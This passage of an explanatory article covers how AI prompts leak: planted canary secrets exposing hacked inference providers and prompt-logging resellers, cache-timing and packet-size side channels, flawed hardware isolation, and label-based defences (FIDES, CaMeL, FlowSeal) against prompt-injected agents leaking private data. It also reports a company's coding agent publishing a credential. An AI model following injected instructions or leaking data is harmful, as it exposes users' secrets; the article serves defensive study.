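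1. From July to November, the researchers created secrets that existed nowhere else, including AWS keys for empty accounts, passwords, web links and references to private code repositories.
2. They put each secret in one prompt and sent that prompt to one provider. They recorded the time, the route and any privacy settings.
3. They controlled the accounts and servers that the secrets pointed to, so they could see every attempt to use one.
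4. When someone tried a secret, they looked up the prompt that had carried it.

Faisal (2026), in *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts*, says this revealed exactly which link in the chain had leaked, but that is true only if the provider handled the request alone. If the provider forwarded it, the secret identifies the route but not which company on it leaked. Dragos had this problem with a key sent through a router that quietly passed some of its traffic to a marketplace of resellers. To investigate further, the researchers traced about 2,000 routes and found several hundred systems they could not identify, according to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026).

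### Break-ins at three providers

The earliest of the three breaches began in mid-July, and none of the providers knew about theirs until Dragos told them. In the largest, attackers took every request that Dragos sent to one provider during a few short periods in late October. Those requests contained a couple of hundred AWS keys. The provider had rejected some of the requests before they reached a model, so the attackers must have been copying traffic where it arrived, and the model's behaviour could not have affected what they got.

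The attackers tested some keys within hours, searched the accounts for stored files and further credentials, and tried to create new users to keep their access. In all, they made tens of thousands of requests to AWS. One attacker, working from a single rented server, used secrets from two of the providers and so had probably broken into both.

In the other two breaches, some of the stolen prompts were marked ZDR. This does not prove that those providers broke their promise, because an attacker who copies requests as they arrive doesn't need a stored copy. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Moore as saying that a privacy flag "doesn't help when the attacker is already inside."

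The canaries travelled alongside real customers' requests, and Dragos considers it almost certain that the attackers copied those too.

### Resellers who read the prompts

Other leaks happened without a break-in. On the marketplace, anyone can offer to run a model, and the cheapest seller gets the request. Some sellers, who appeared to be individuals on home internet connections, offered very low prices and logged whatever came through. One, using a Mac in France, took passwords from two prompts and typed them by hand into Dragos's test servers, then tried several of the AWS keys from the same computer. Another seller was adding about 1,000 hidden tokens to every prompt.

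Dragos does not name the marketplace or link it to OpenRouter. Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*, reports from the study that some of the cheap capacity on such marketplaces runs on stolen keys, so a low price can be a warning.

### Links opened despite privacy settings

The study published rates for only one Chinese AI laboratory, which Dragos does not name. The laboratory's systems opened the secret links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models between July and October. They did so for about two-thirds of requests marked ZDR or "no data collection", so these settings did not appear to reduce the rate. The same thing happened when the researchers reached the laboratory's models through American hosts.

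A visit to a link shows that software extracted it from the prompt, but not that anyone kept the prompt. There is stronger evidence of storage in one case, where someone posted a link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace application, 24 days after the researchers sent the prompt containing it. Within two minutes, three desktop computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai had opened the link. Dragos had disclosed only its first eight characters, so the person who posted it must have had access to a stored copy. A large American provider also kept visiting a link for more than two months after a single request to its search service.

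These findings don't measure the share of all prompts that leak, because the researchers chose which services to test and how often, and most published results describe particular cases.

### Why an unused canary proves little

If nobody uses a canary, nobody may have read the prompt, but a thief might also have copied the prompt and not searched it yet, recognised the bait, or wanted something other than credentials. The link that surfaced in Feishu would have looked safe for the first 24 days.

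Suppose a thief steals 20 prompts and tries each secret with a probability of 10%, independently of the others. The chance that he uses none of them is

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12,

so about one theft in eight would go unnoticed. Planting more canaries helps against this thief, but not against one who never touches credentials. A competitor looking for the Lisbon budget could read every prompt without setting off an alarm.

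### How the companies responded

OpenRouter announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (22 November 2026) that it had removed three providers and notified all potentially affected customers. It also withdrew zero data retention (ZDR) eligibility from 125 endpoints, each of which is one provider's connection for one model. Dragos had flagged some of the providers, and OpenRouter removed other endpoints as a precaution, so 125 is not a count of proven violations. The findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself.

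OpenRouter is adapting the canary method for continuous testing and checking whether hosts forward requests to third parties. It will require assurances and validation before making an endpoint eligible again. By 1 December it had not named the three providers. Cornelißen notes that neither OpenRouter nor Dragos has said whether these are the three that attackers broke into.

Several companies have described their own incidents. The table draws on Cornelißen for the first three and on anoni.net for MiniMax.

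| Company | What it reported | Requests affected |
|---|---|---|
| Together AI | An intruder downloaded stored samples of customers' prompts | Three models, mainly on 24 June and 4, 8 and 14 July |
| Phala | An attacker took over a model server and could read requests during processing | One DeepSeek model through OpenRouter, 21 October to 8 November |
| Novita | A routing error sent some requests to MiniMax's own service, where third parties may have read or stored them | MiniMax models, with no dates given |
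| MiniMax | Its security monitoring extracted links from forwarded requests and opened some of them | Some forwarded requests, including ones marked ZDR |

Together AI had collected the samples for software testing. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that one of the company's programming agents then published a credential for the private store that held them. The samples contained five of the researchers' decoys. The company has since made ZDR the default for new accounts. This would help prevent a repeat, because an intruder cannot download samples that were never stored. It would not have protected Phala's customers, whose attacker could read requests as the server processed them.

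MiniMax says it has deleted the recorded links and turned off monitoring on the forwarding routes it has confirmed. In the requests it checked, it found no sign that prompts or answers had reached third parties, apart from the links that were opened. Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax's models, is more cautious and tells anyone who used any of three MiniMax models on its platform to treat every secret they sent as exposed and to revoke any keys or passwords.

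### How a shared cache reveals a prompt

A host can also leak information about one customer's prompt to another through response times, even if neither customer has access to the host's logs. A transformer's intermediate results for the beginning of a text don't depend on what follows. If two requests begin with the same 5,000 tokens, the host can process those tokens once, cache the results and reuse them, so the second answer starts sooner.

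An attacker can use the difference in time to test a guess:

1. The victim sends a long prompt, and the host caches its intermediate results.
2. The attacker, who has his own account with the same host, sends a prompt that begins with his guess at the victim's text.
3. He measures how long the first token of the answer takes to arrive.
4. He compares that time with the times for texts that nobody has sent before. If his answer is clearly faster, and the host shares its cache between customers, someone has probably sent the same text recently.

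The guess has to match from the first token, which makes the attack impractical against most private text. The attack is more realistic when only one detail is unknown. If an attacker knew every word of a salary letter up to the amount, and knew that the amount was a multiple of 100 euros between 30,000 and 130,000, he would have about 1,000 guesses to try. Each guess enters the cache when he sends it, so he can measure it cleanly only once until the host clears it from the cache. Hosts also tend to match text in blocks of many tokens, so he may need to know some of the words after the amount.

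Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers for this weakness. They sent random text from one account, then sent prompts with the same beginning from another account and compared the response times with those for new text. They detected caching at eight providers and caches shared between customers at seven, including OpenAI. The researchers supplied the text for both accounts, so the audit shows that the leak was possible but not whether anyone had exploited it. At least five providers made changes after the researchers reported the problem.

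The usual fix is to give each customer a separate cache. OpenAI and Anthropic state in their documentation that organisations do not share caches. vLLM, which many hosts use to run open models, lets an operator mix a private value into the cache's labels so that only requests with the same value can match. People within an organisation may still share a cache. If Dana's whole company uses a single account, a colleague could in theory test guesses about her prompts by timing the responses, though the application writes the beginning of each prompt and would usually prevent him from controlling it.

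### What encrypted traffic reveals

Someone who can see only the encrypted connection, such as an internet provider or another user of a café's wireless network, can sometimes work out the topic of a conversation. Chat products usually stream an answer, sending each piece as the model writes it. Encryption hides the text of each piece but barely changes its length. If every packet carries one token and 100 bytes of overhead, the tokens "The", " meeting" and " moved" produce packets of 103, 108 and 106 bytes. The intervals between packets also show how long the model took to write each piece.

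An observer first holds many conversations with the service the victim uses, some on the topic that interests him and some on other subjects. He records the packet sizes and times and trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart. Then he runs the classifier on the victim's traffic.

McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft tested this in *Whisper Leak* (2025). They compared 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering with 11,716 unrelated questions. Across 28 models, the classifiers often separated the two groups almost perfectly. The researchers also estimated that, for many models, a classifier could find 5% to 20% of the conversations on the target topic without any false alarms, even if only one conversation in 10,000 concerned it.

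That last result is less certain than it sounds. Even if a classifier raised no false alarms on any of the 11,716 unrelated questions, its true false alarm rate could be as high as about one in 3,900. At that rate, an observer of 10,000 conversations would get two or three false alarms for every relevant conversation, and would miss most of the relevant ones. The attack also reveals only a topic the observer has chosen in advance. A government that wanted to find people who ask about a banned subject might accept these limits.

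OpenAI and Microsoft responded by adding random text of varying length to each piece of a streamed answer, and Mistral made a similar change. Microsoft found that its fix reduced the attack to a level it no longer considers a practical risk. McDonald and Bar Or also tested sending several tokens together and inserting fake packets. Each defence made the classifiers less accurate, but none stopped the attack completely. An application can hide the individual tokens by turning streaming off, but the total length stays visible and the user has to wait for the whole answer.

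### Removing details before sending

The simplest way to protect text from every company along the route is not to send it. Dana's software could delete her health note before sending her budget question, since the answer doesn't depend on it. It could also replace names with placeholders, as with keys, sending "Employee A" and "Employee B" instead of "R. Okafor" and "M. Lindqvist". This takes little computation and works whichever host receives the request.

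Details that the model needs are harder to hide. If Dana's personnel department asks how much more Lindqvist earns than Okafor, the model has to receive two numbers. The software could multiply both salaries by a secret factor such as 0.37 and send 22,755 and 27,454, which still gives the right answer of about 21%. But anyone who already knows one salary can work out the factor and then the other salary. The method also fails if the department asks whether either salary is below a legal minimum.

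Details other than names can identify people. A reader could recognise "Employee A, who organised the Lisbon launch and does not take overnight flights" from public information about the launch. Software that removes personal details misses some, as secret scanners do. The user also has to trust the software and anyone who can read its table of replacements.

### Shortening the route or running a model locally

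Customers can also involve fewer companies by buying directly from the model's provider, which removes the router and any resellers. Dragos calls this the smallest exposure available from an outside service, though the provider still receives the data. For customers who need a router, Dragos recommends choosing the hosts by name and checking that privacy settings change where requests go.

Running a model on one's own computer removes the outside host. Ollama and llama.cpp are free and can run open models this way, although Ollama also has a cloud mode that runs models on remote servers. The cheapest complete machine Dragos lists for running models locally is NVIDIA's DGX Spark, at $6,950. Dragos says that for most teams, local models make sense only for their most sensitive work. A company that runs its own model also has to install updates and protect the machine, and it can use only models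 whose developers allow downloads.

A local model can still expose data through the application's logs or an agent's web browser. If the machine serves a whole department, a badly configured log or cache may also expose one employee's prompts to another.

### Hardware-isolated processing

Some hosts offer a compromise in which they run the model but cannot read the prompts. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, explains how this works:

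1. The host runs the model's software in a trusted execution environment, a protected area that special hardware isolates from the rest of the machine.
2. The hardware signs a certificate, called an attestation, that identifies the code running inside.
3. The user's software compares the certificate with published fingerprints of the code, which anyone can inspect.
4. If they match, it encrypts the prompt so that only the code inside the protected area can read it.

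If the published code stores nothing, the attestation is evidence that the host is keeping its zero-data-retention promise, whereas an ordinary host can only say that it is. The user still has to trust the chip's manufacturer, the code inside, and whoever checked that code.

Two incidents in autumn 2026 show where this can fail. Phala sells only hardware-isolated processing, but an attacker took over a Phala server running in a developer mode that bypassed the isolation. Miller argues that the isolation should have stopped the attack if Phala had used it properly. A customer whose software checked the attestation thoroughly might have noticed the problem. However, many of Phala's requests came through OpenRouter, and customers who rely on a router to check the attestation must also trust the router.

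NEAR AI's isolation was working, but the software inside it had a flaw. The company ran its models with SGLang, an open-source program with an administrative function that can run incoming data as code. NEAR AI had not set a password for that function, and in early November an attacker reached it through a second flaw, in NEAR AI's own proxy. NEAR AI (2026) says the attacker could have observed requests on one server, including those in confidential mode. It has fixed the flaw on all its servers. A company that ran SGLang on its own machines with the same settings could have had the same problem.

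Checking the code takes skilled work, and Miller knows of only one professional audit, from 2025, of the software behind these services. Volunteers do most of the other checking. One group, teemoon, pointed out the missing password in August but did not find the two flaws that made the missing password dangerous. In November another researcher, KTibow, reported a weakness in the end-to-end encryption of Venice, a reseller of such services. The key that determines who can read the answer was sent outside the encryption, so an insider at Venice could have replaced it with their own. Volunteers, including Miller, had reviewed the same code four times since March and missed this weakness.

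## Tracking permissions as data moves through an agent

Hardware isolation can stop a host from reading Dana's prompt, but it can't stop her assistant from emailing the budget to the caterer. Permission filters in search can't stop that either, because they only control which passages enter the context window. Software outside the model has to keep a list of permitted readers for each item and check it again before the assistant sends anything.

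Information-flow control means attaching labels to data, carrying them to everything derived from it, and checking them before data leaves. Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, from June 2026, describes three steps for an agent:

1. Software labels each item the agent reads, recording who may read it and whether it comes from a trusted source.
2. When the agent produces something new, software gives it the combined restrictions of all its sources.
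3. Before each tool call, software compares the labels with a policy. It then allows the call, blocks it or asks a person.

The model plays no part in the check, so an attacker who confuses the model doesn't change the result.

### Combining reader lists

A label can be as simple as "public" or "private". A reader list is more precise, because it names everyone who may read an item. If R(*x*) is the reader list of *x*, then anything the agent derives from *x*₁ to *x*ₙ has the reader list

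R(*y*) = R(*x*₁) ∩ R(*x*₂) ∩ … ∩ R(*x*ₙ).

The symbol ∩ stands for intersection, which keeps only the people on every list. The agent may send *y* to a group only if every member is in R(*y*).

In Microsoft's example, Alex asks an agent to deal with the unanswered emails in his inbox. One is from Priya and contains a preview of the quarterly sales. Another is from Marco, who is curious about the sales but isn't allowed to see them yet. The readers of each email are its sender and its recipient, so once the agent has read both, anything it writes has the reader list

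{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}.

Marco is not on the list, so the agent needs approval to send him a reply. If Priya had copied Marco in on her email, the list would be {Alex, Marco}, and the agent could reply automatically. No attacker is involved in this example, but the rule would work the same way if Marco's email contained hidden instructions.

The rule also applies regardless of the reply's content. Even "Thanks, I'll get back to you on Monday" gets the reader list {Alex}, because the model wrote it with Priya's figures in its context window.

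Trust labels combine in the same cautious way, so text with even one untrusted source counts as untrusted. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) bases one policy on each kind of label. An agent may take a consequential action only if no untrusted text has influenced the decision, and it may send data only to people on the data's reader list. The reader-list policy alone doesn't stop an agent from obeying an injected instruction, but it limits what the agent can leak by obeying. In the GitHub MCP demonstration, the agent had read both a stranger's issue and a private repository, so either policy would have stopped it from posting publicly.

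### How restrictions accumulate

A reader list can only get shorter as an agent reads more. Suppose a company has 50 employees and each document is open to a random 80% of them. After ten documents, an average of

50 × 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 5

employees may read what the agent writes. Real permissions overlap more than random ones, but the list still shrinks. Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, use an established name for the problem, label creep.

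In Dana's context window, the company's instructions, her health note and the salary file all have different permitted readers. Unless someone is on all three lists, the assistant is not allowed to show its answer to anybody, including Dana.

With simple labels, an agent that reads one private file can no longer publish anything. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) gives the example of an agent that sorts bug reports. A stranger's report contains a hidden instruction to read a file of secrets and post its contents. When the agent opens the file, the software labels its context window private. The commenting tool accepts only public data, so the software blocks the comment, as intended. But it would also block a harmless answer to the next bug report, because the file is still in the window.

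### Variables and an isolated model

One remedy is to keep restricted text out of the main model's window. Software stores a tool's result in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name, such as #read_emails_0. If Alex asks the agent to send his three latest emails to a colleague, the model can write a tool call that contains the variable's name, and the software fills in the text when it runs the call. Because the model hasn't read the restricted text, its window's label doesn't change. The software checks the emails' own labels against the colleague's name before sending them.

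Costa and colleagues' system, FIDES, hides a result only if adding it would make the context window's label more restrictive. Other results stay readable, which helps the model plan.

A model can't summarise an email if it sees only the name of the variable that holds it. FIDES therefore lets the main model send a question and a variable to an isolated model, which has no tools. FIDES stores the answer in a new variable with the combined label of the answer's sources. This follows the Dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023. If an email tells the isolated model to forward the inbox to a stranger, the model can't do so because it can only write text. It can still write a bad summary, and Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that tells it to leave the summary empty.

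Sometimes the main model has to learn something before it can choose the next step. If Alex asks the agent to check his email for a meeting request and add any meeting to his calendar, FIDES can proceed like this:

1. The agent reads the emails into a variable.
2. The isolated model answers whether they contain a meeting request, and the software restricts the answer to yes or no.
3. The main model reads that one word.
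4. If the answer is yes, the isolated model extracts the date, time and guests into another variable.
5. The main model passes that variable to the calendar tool without reading it.

A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, so an attacker has almost no room to put an instruction in it. An operator could therefore write a policy that lets such answers through. But a series of answers can still reveal a secret. Fourteen are enough to identify a four-digit PIN, so the policy also has to limit how many it lets through.

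### Separate windows for separate tasks

An agent can also avoid mixing labels by starting a new window for each task. If it handles each email in Alex's inbox separately, the window for Marco's email contains nothing from Priya, so the reply's reader list is {Alex, Marco}. The reply can go out without anyone's approval, and it can't contain the sales figures because they were never in the window.

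The component that assigns the tasks must not spread one email's restrictions to the others. If a model reads the whole inbox and then writes instructions for answering Marco, those instructions have the reader list {Alex}. An ordinary program can avoid this by passing the emails on one at a time. The method fails when the task itself needs both emails, for example if Marco asks for a date that is recorded only in Priya's email.

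### Dropping labels that made no difference

Siddiqui and colleagues instead drop the labels of inputs that the answer didn't need. In one of their examples, a user asks for the population of New York City, and a search returns a trusted page and an untrusted one. The trusted page is enough to answer the question, so the answer needn't be labeled untrusted.

Their method has four steps:

1. The model answers with everything in the window.
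2. Software removes the more restricted inputs and measures how much less likely that answer becomes.
3. If the change is below a threshold, λ, the software accepts the less restrictive label.
4. The model writes a new answer from the remaining inputs, and the software discards the original.

The measure is perplexity, which is 1 divided by the average (geometric mean) probability the model gives each token. Suppose the model gives every token of the answer a probability of 0.8 with a restricted document in the window and 0.7 without it. Removing the document raises perplexity from 1.25 to about 1.43. This increase of about 0.18 is below the 0.2 threshold the researchers used in their agent test, so the software would drop the document and its label.

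The model can misjudge which inputs mattered, and an attacker can make this mistake more likely. The mistake may spoil the new answer, but the answer cannot contain text that was removed from the window before the model wrote it.

With the smaller of two Llama 2 models, the method found a better label in 17 of the 20 conversations where one was possible, and with the larger it did so in 19. It did worse on questions about news articles, where it improved 57% of the improvable labels with the smaller model and 39% with the larger. The models are old, the tests are mostly small, and the results depend on all the original labels being correct. The method also needs extra model calls. It needs only a few when there are two possible labels, but 14 documents with unrelated reader lists can combine in 16,384 ways.

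### What FIDES prevented and what it cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated tasks in office work, travel, banking and the chat application Slack, with attacks hidden in the data. The table shows their results with GPT-4o. The task columns give the share of tasks completed without an attack.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
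|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The checks stopped the attacks, but they cut the ordinary agent's average task completion across the four settings from 84% to 42%. FIDES, which adds variables and an isolated model to the checks, averaged 50%. Without its checks, FIDES still let 21 attacks through, because the main model could open an untrusted variable and follow instructions in it.

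Some performance was lost because GPT-4o often confused variable names or failed to use the isolated model. With OpenAI's reasoning model o1, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks instead of 41%. Newer models would probably do better, but no model can complete a task that the policy forbids. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy is designed to prevent.

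The zeros for FIDES with checks mean that no attack broke the policy. The benchmark's own scoring counted three successful attacks, which Costa and colleagues discounted after reading the records. Their reasons for discounting attacks included calls that the software had blocked and Slack messages that the policy allowed. They also marked every field that the benchmark's attacks use as untrusted, which guaranteed correct labels, and an operator can't count on that. In these tests FIDES hid data only because it was untrusted, never because it was confidential, so the results don't show how much less an agent gets done when it has to hide confidential data from itself.

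### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, also separates planning from reading. The main model writes its plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks the origin of the data at every tool call. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, welcomed it after two and a half years of what he called "alarmingly little progress".

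According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), CaMeL was much more secure on AgentDojo than three simpler defences, with a comparatively modest drop in completed tasks. One of the three, tool filtering, removes the tools a task doesn't need. Another marks untrusted text, and the third repeats the user's request after it, so both still depend on the model.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) identifies the choice of Python as a weakness because the language's error handling and other features make it hard to prove where information can go. For example, a program that stops with an error whenever a salary exceeds a limit reveals whether the salary is above that limit, even if it never prints the salary. The paper recommends a simpler language designed for security.

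### A model that approves releases

FlowSeal, which Shim and colleagues presented in September 2026, combines labels with a model's judgement. Software labels private records with their owners, using information such as an email's sender or a document's access list. It then intercepts every tool call that writes or shares something. It allows the call if the owner trusts the recipient and blocks it if the recipient is on a blocklist. For any other recipient, it gives a separate model the protected records the agent has read and the text the agent is trying to send, and that model replies with one word, SAFE or BLOCKED.

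Such a system can catch leaks that the agent doesn't recognise. In one attack that Shim and colleagues devised, an outsider gives the agent a list of true and false entries about a patient and asks it to delete the false ones. The agent writes nothing private, but its deletions reveal which entries are true. Another attack uses an email that asks for only the word "completed" and a shared page that asks for the details.

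Both attacks had defeated written consent rules, but with FlowSeal they leaked 2.3% and 2.2% of protected items. Across all attacks in the simulated tests, the leak rate with FlowSeal ranged from 0% to 3.3%. FlowSeal completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best prompt-based defence.

Shim and colleagues also replaced the checking model with a fixed answer. The table shows the effect on an attack that invites the agent to add its notes to a shared page.

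| Check on text for unknown recipients | Protected items leaked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Always blocks | 1.3% | 0% |
| Separate model decides | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| Always allows | 24.9% | 79.4% |

The first row shows unmitigated label creep. Every recipient in the test was unknown and nobody answered requests for consent, so an agent that had read a protected record could do nothing useful. The checking model makes FlowSeal practical. Shim and colleagues prove that no protected record reaches an unauthorised recipient unless that model makes a mistake, but they report that it can miss paraphrases.

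With FlowSeal, the agent also often fails to share data when it should. In tests where the owner would have agreed, it completed 32.7% of the disclosures, compared with 61% to 86% for the prompt-based defences, mainly because it asked for consent less often. The study doesn't cover prompt injection and didn't run FIDES. It wrongly describes FIDES as leaving enforcement to the model, when in fact FIDES checks each tool call in ordinary software.

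### What Microsoft and GitHub have built

Microsoft and GitHub have turned these ideas into working software, but most of it is experimental. If the user turns the feature on, GitHub's MCP server labels text from public repositories as public and untrusted, and text from private ones as private and trusted. An experimental setting in GitHub Copilot CLI, a programming agent, keeps a running label for the context window and checks it before certain GitHub tools run. The setting doesn't yet cover every tool, or any other MCP server.

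Microsoft also includes FIDES in its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. Microsoft labels the feature experimental and offers it only in the Python version. The framework has three levels of confidentiality, for public data, private data and data tied to a user's identity. Those levels can't express that Priya may read something and Marco may not. Microsoft has released a separate gateway for that purpose, which adds reader lists to the results of some of its email and chat tools.

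GitHub's Agentic Workflows use a related system in which data from a private repository carries that repository's tag. An agent that has read two private repositories carries both tags and may write only to a place that has both. When GitHub Next described this system, the workflows recorded the tags but didn't yet enforce them. GitHub appears to have started enforcing them since then, given that in July 2026 it let workflow authors opt out of default protections.

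### Labels and tools that the check misses

A label check is reliable only if the labels are correct. Microsoft's Agent Framework treats output from an unlabelled tool as untrusted and public. This default, which Microsoft calls secure, protects against hidden instructions but not against leaks. If an operator forgets to label the payroll tool, the software treats every salary it returns as public.

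Labels can also reproduce an earlier mistake. If a manager accidentally shared a folder of redundancy plans with the whole company, its label lists everyone there as a permitted reader. FIDES takes an email's permitted readers from its addresses, so if the sender chose the wrong address, the label includes the wrong person.

The software also has to check every channel through which data can leave. If an agent can run commands that reach the internet but the software checks only email, the labels on the data won't stop it from leaving through those commands. A link or an image in an answer can also carry data out. Microsoft suggests treating links to unapproved sites as public channels, so that an answer based on private data can't include one.

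### Who approves an exception

Strict labels block many harmless messages, so a real system needs a way to make exceptions, usually by asking a person. Microsoft warns that constant requests for approval make people less careful. Labels can reduce the number of requests and make each one more useful. In Microsoft's sample policy for its Teams chat product, software names the channel members who are not on the message's reader list. A person can judge "This would show Priya's sales figures to Marco" much more easily than "Allow send_message?"

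But the same sample policy skips that comparison when everything in the agent's window is trusted, on the grounds that no attacker can have caused the message and the user presumably intended it. Models also make mistakes when no attacker is involved. If a payroll manager asks a bot a question in a shared channel, the salary file counts as a trusted internal document, and the policy would let the bot post data from it without asking anyone.

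The person who approves a request to share data also needs the right to share it. Alex is allowed to read Priya's sales figures, but that doesn't mean he is allowed to give them to Marco. Asking Alex for approval helps keep him from sharing them by accident but does little to protect Priya. FlowSeal sends its requests to the data's owner, which is slower but leaves the decision to the person with the right to make it.

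### The answer on the user's screen

Costa and colleagues check labels before tool calls but not, by default, before the agent answers its user. That is reasonable for Alex, who may read everything in his own inbox. It would fail for Dana, because her assistant searches with its own account, so it could open the salary file and show her the salaries without making another tool call. The software therefore has to check that the person who will see the answer, or every member of a shared channel, is on the answer's reader list. Costa and colleagues note that an operator can add this check.

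Operators also have to decide how to label the system prompt. If its reader list contains only the operator's staff, no user is allowed to receive an answer. FIDES avoids this by treating the system prompt as public by default. Under that default, FIDES's labels do not keep the prompt secret.

### Influence that leaves no visible trace

Cautious labels can stop leaks that filters miss. A list of random numbers can statistically reveal a PIN that never appears in it, and a filter that reads the list will find nothing wrong. But because the PIN was in the window when the model wrote the numbers, the software will send them only to people allowed to read the PIN. This is the same rule that stops Alex's agent from sending Marco a harmless "Thanks".

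That protection disappears if the software drops a label because an input seemed to have no influence. Consider again the answer whose tokens each have a probability of 0.8 with the restricted document and 0.7 without it. The threshold treats the two as equivalent, but over 100 tokens the answer is

(0.8 / 0.7)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 630,000

times as likely if the document was in the window. Anyone who could calculate both probabilities would know that it was. Perplexity averages over tokens, so the threshold allows the same small difference per token however long the answer is.

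This is why Siddiqui and colleagues discard the original answer and have the model write a new one without the document. The document can't influence the new text, but an observer might still learn a little from what the software chose to remove, because it made that choice by comparing the results with and without the document.

FlowSeal has no such second step. Its checking model checks for text that reveals or paraphrases a protected record, so it would probably label a list of random numbers SAFE. The default label in FIDES leaves another gap. Fairoze and colleagues put their secret numbers in the system prompt, and software that treats that prompt as public also treats the answers that leak the numbers as public.

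Even correct labels cover only what the agent sends. Costa and colleagues' guarantee excludes timing, packet sizes, and anything an observer can infer from which tools the agent calls and in what order. If an agent posts a public status update every morning, and software blocks the update on the day the agent reads a confidential file, readers can infer from the missing update that something has changed.
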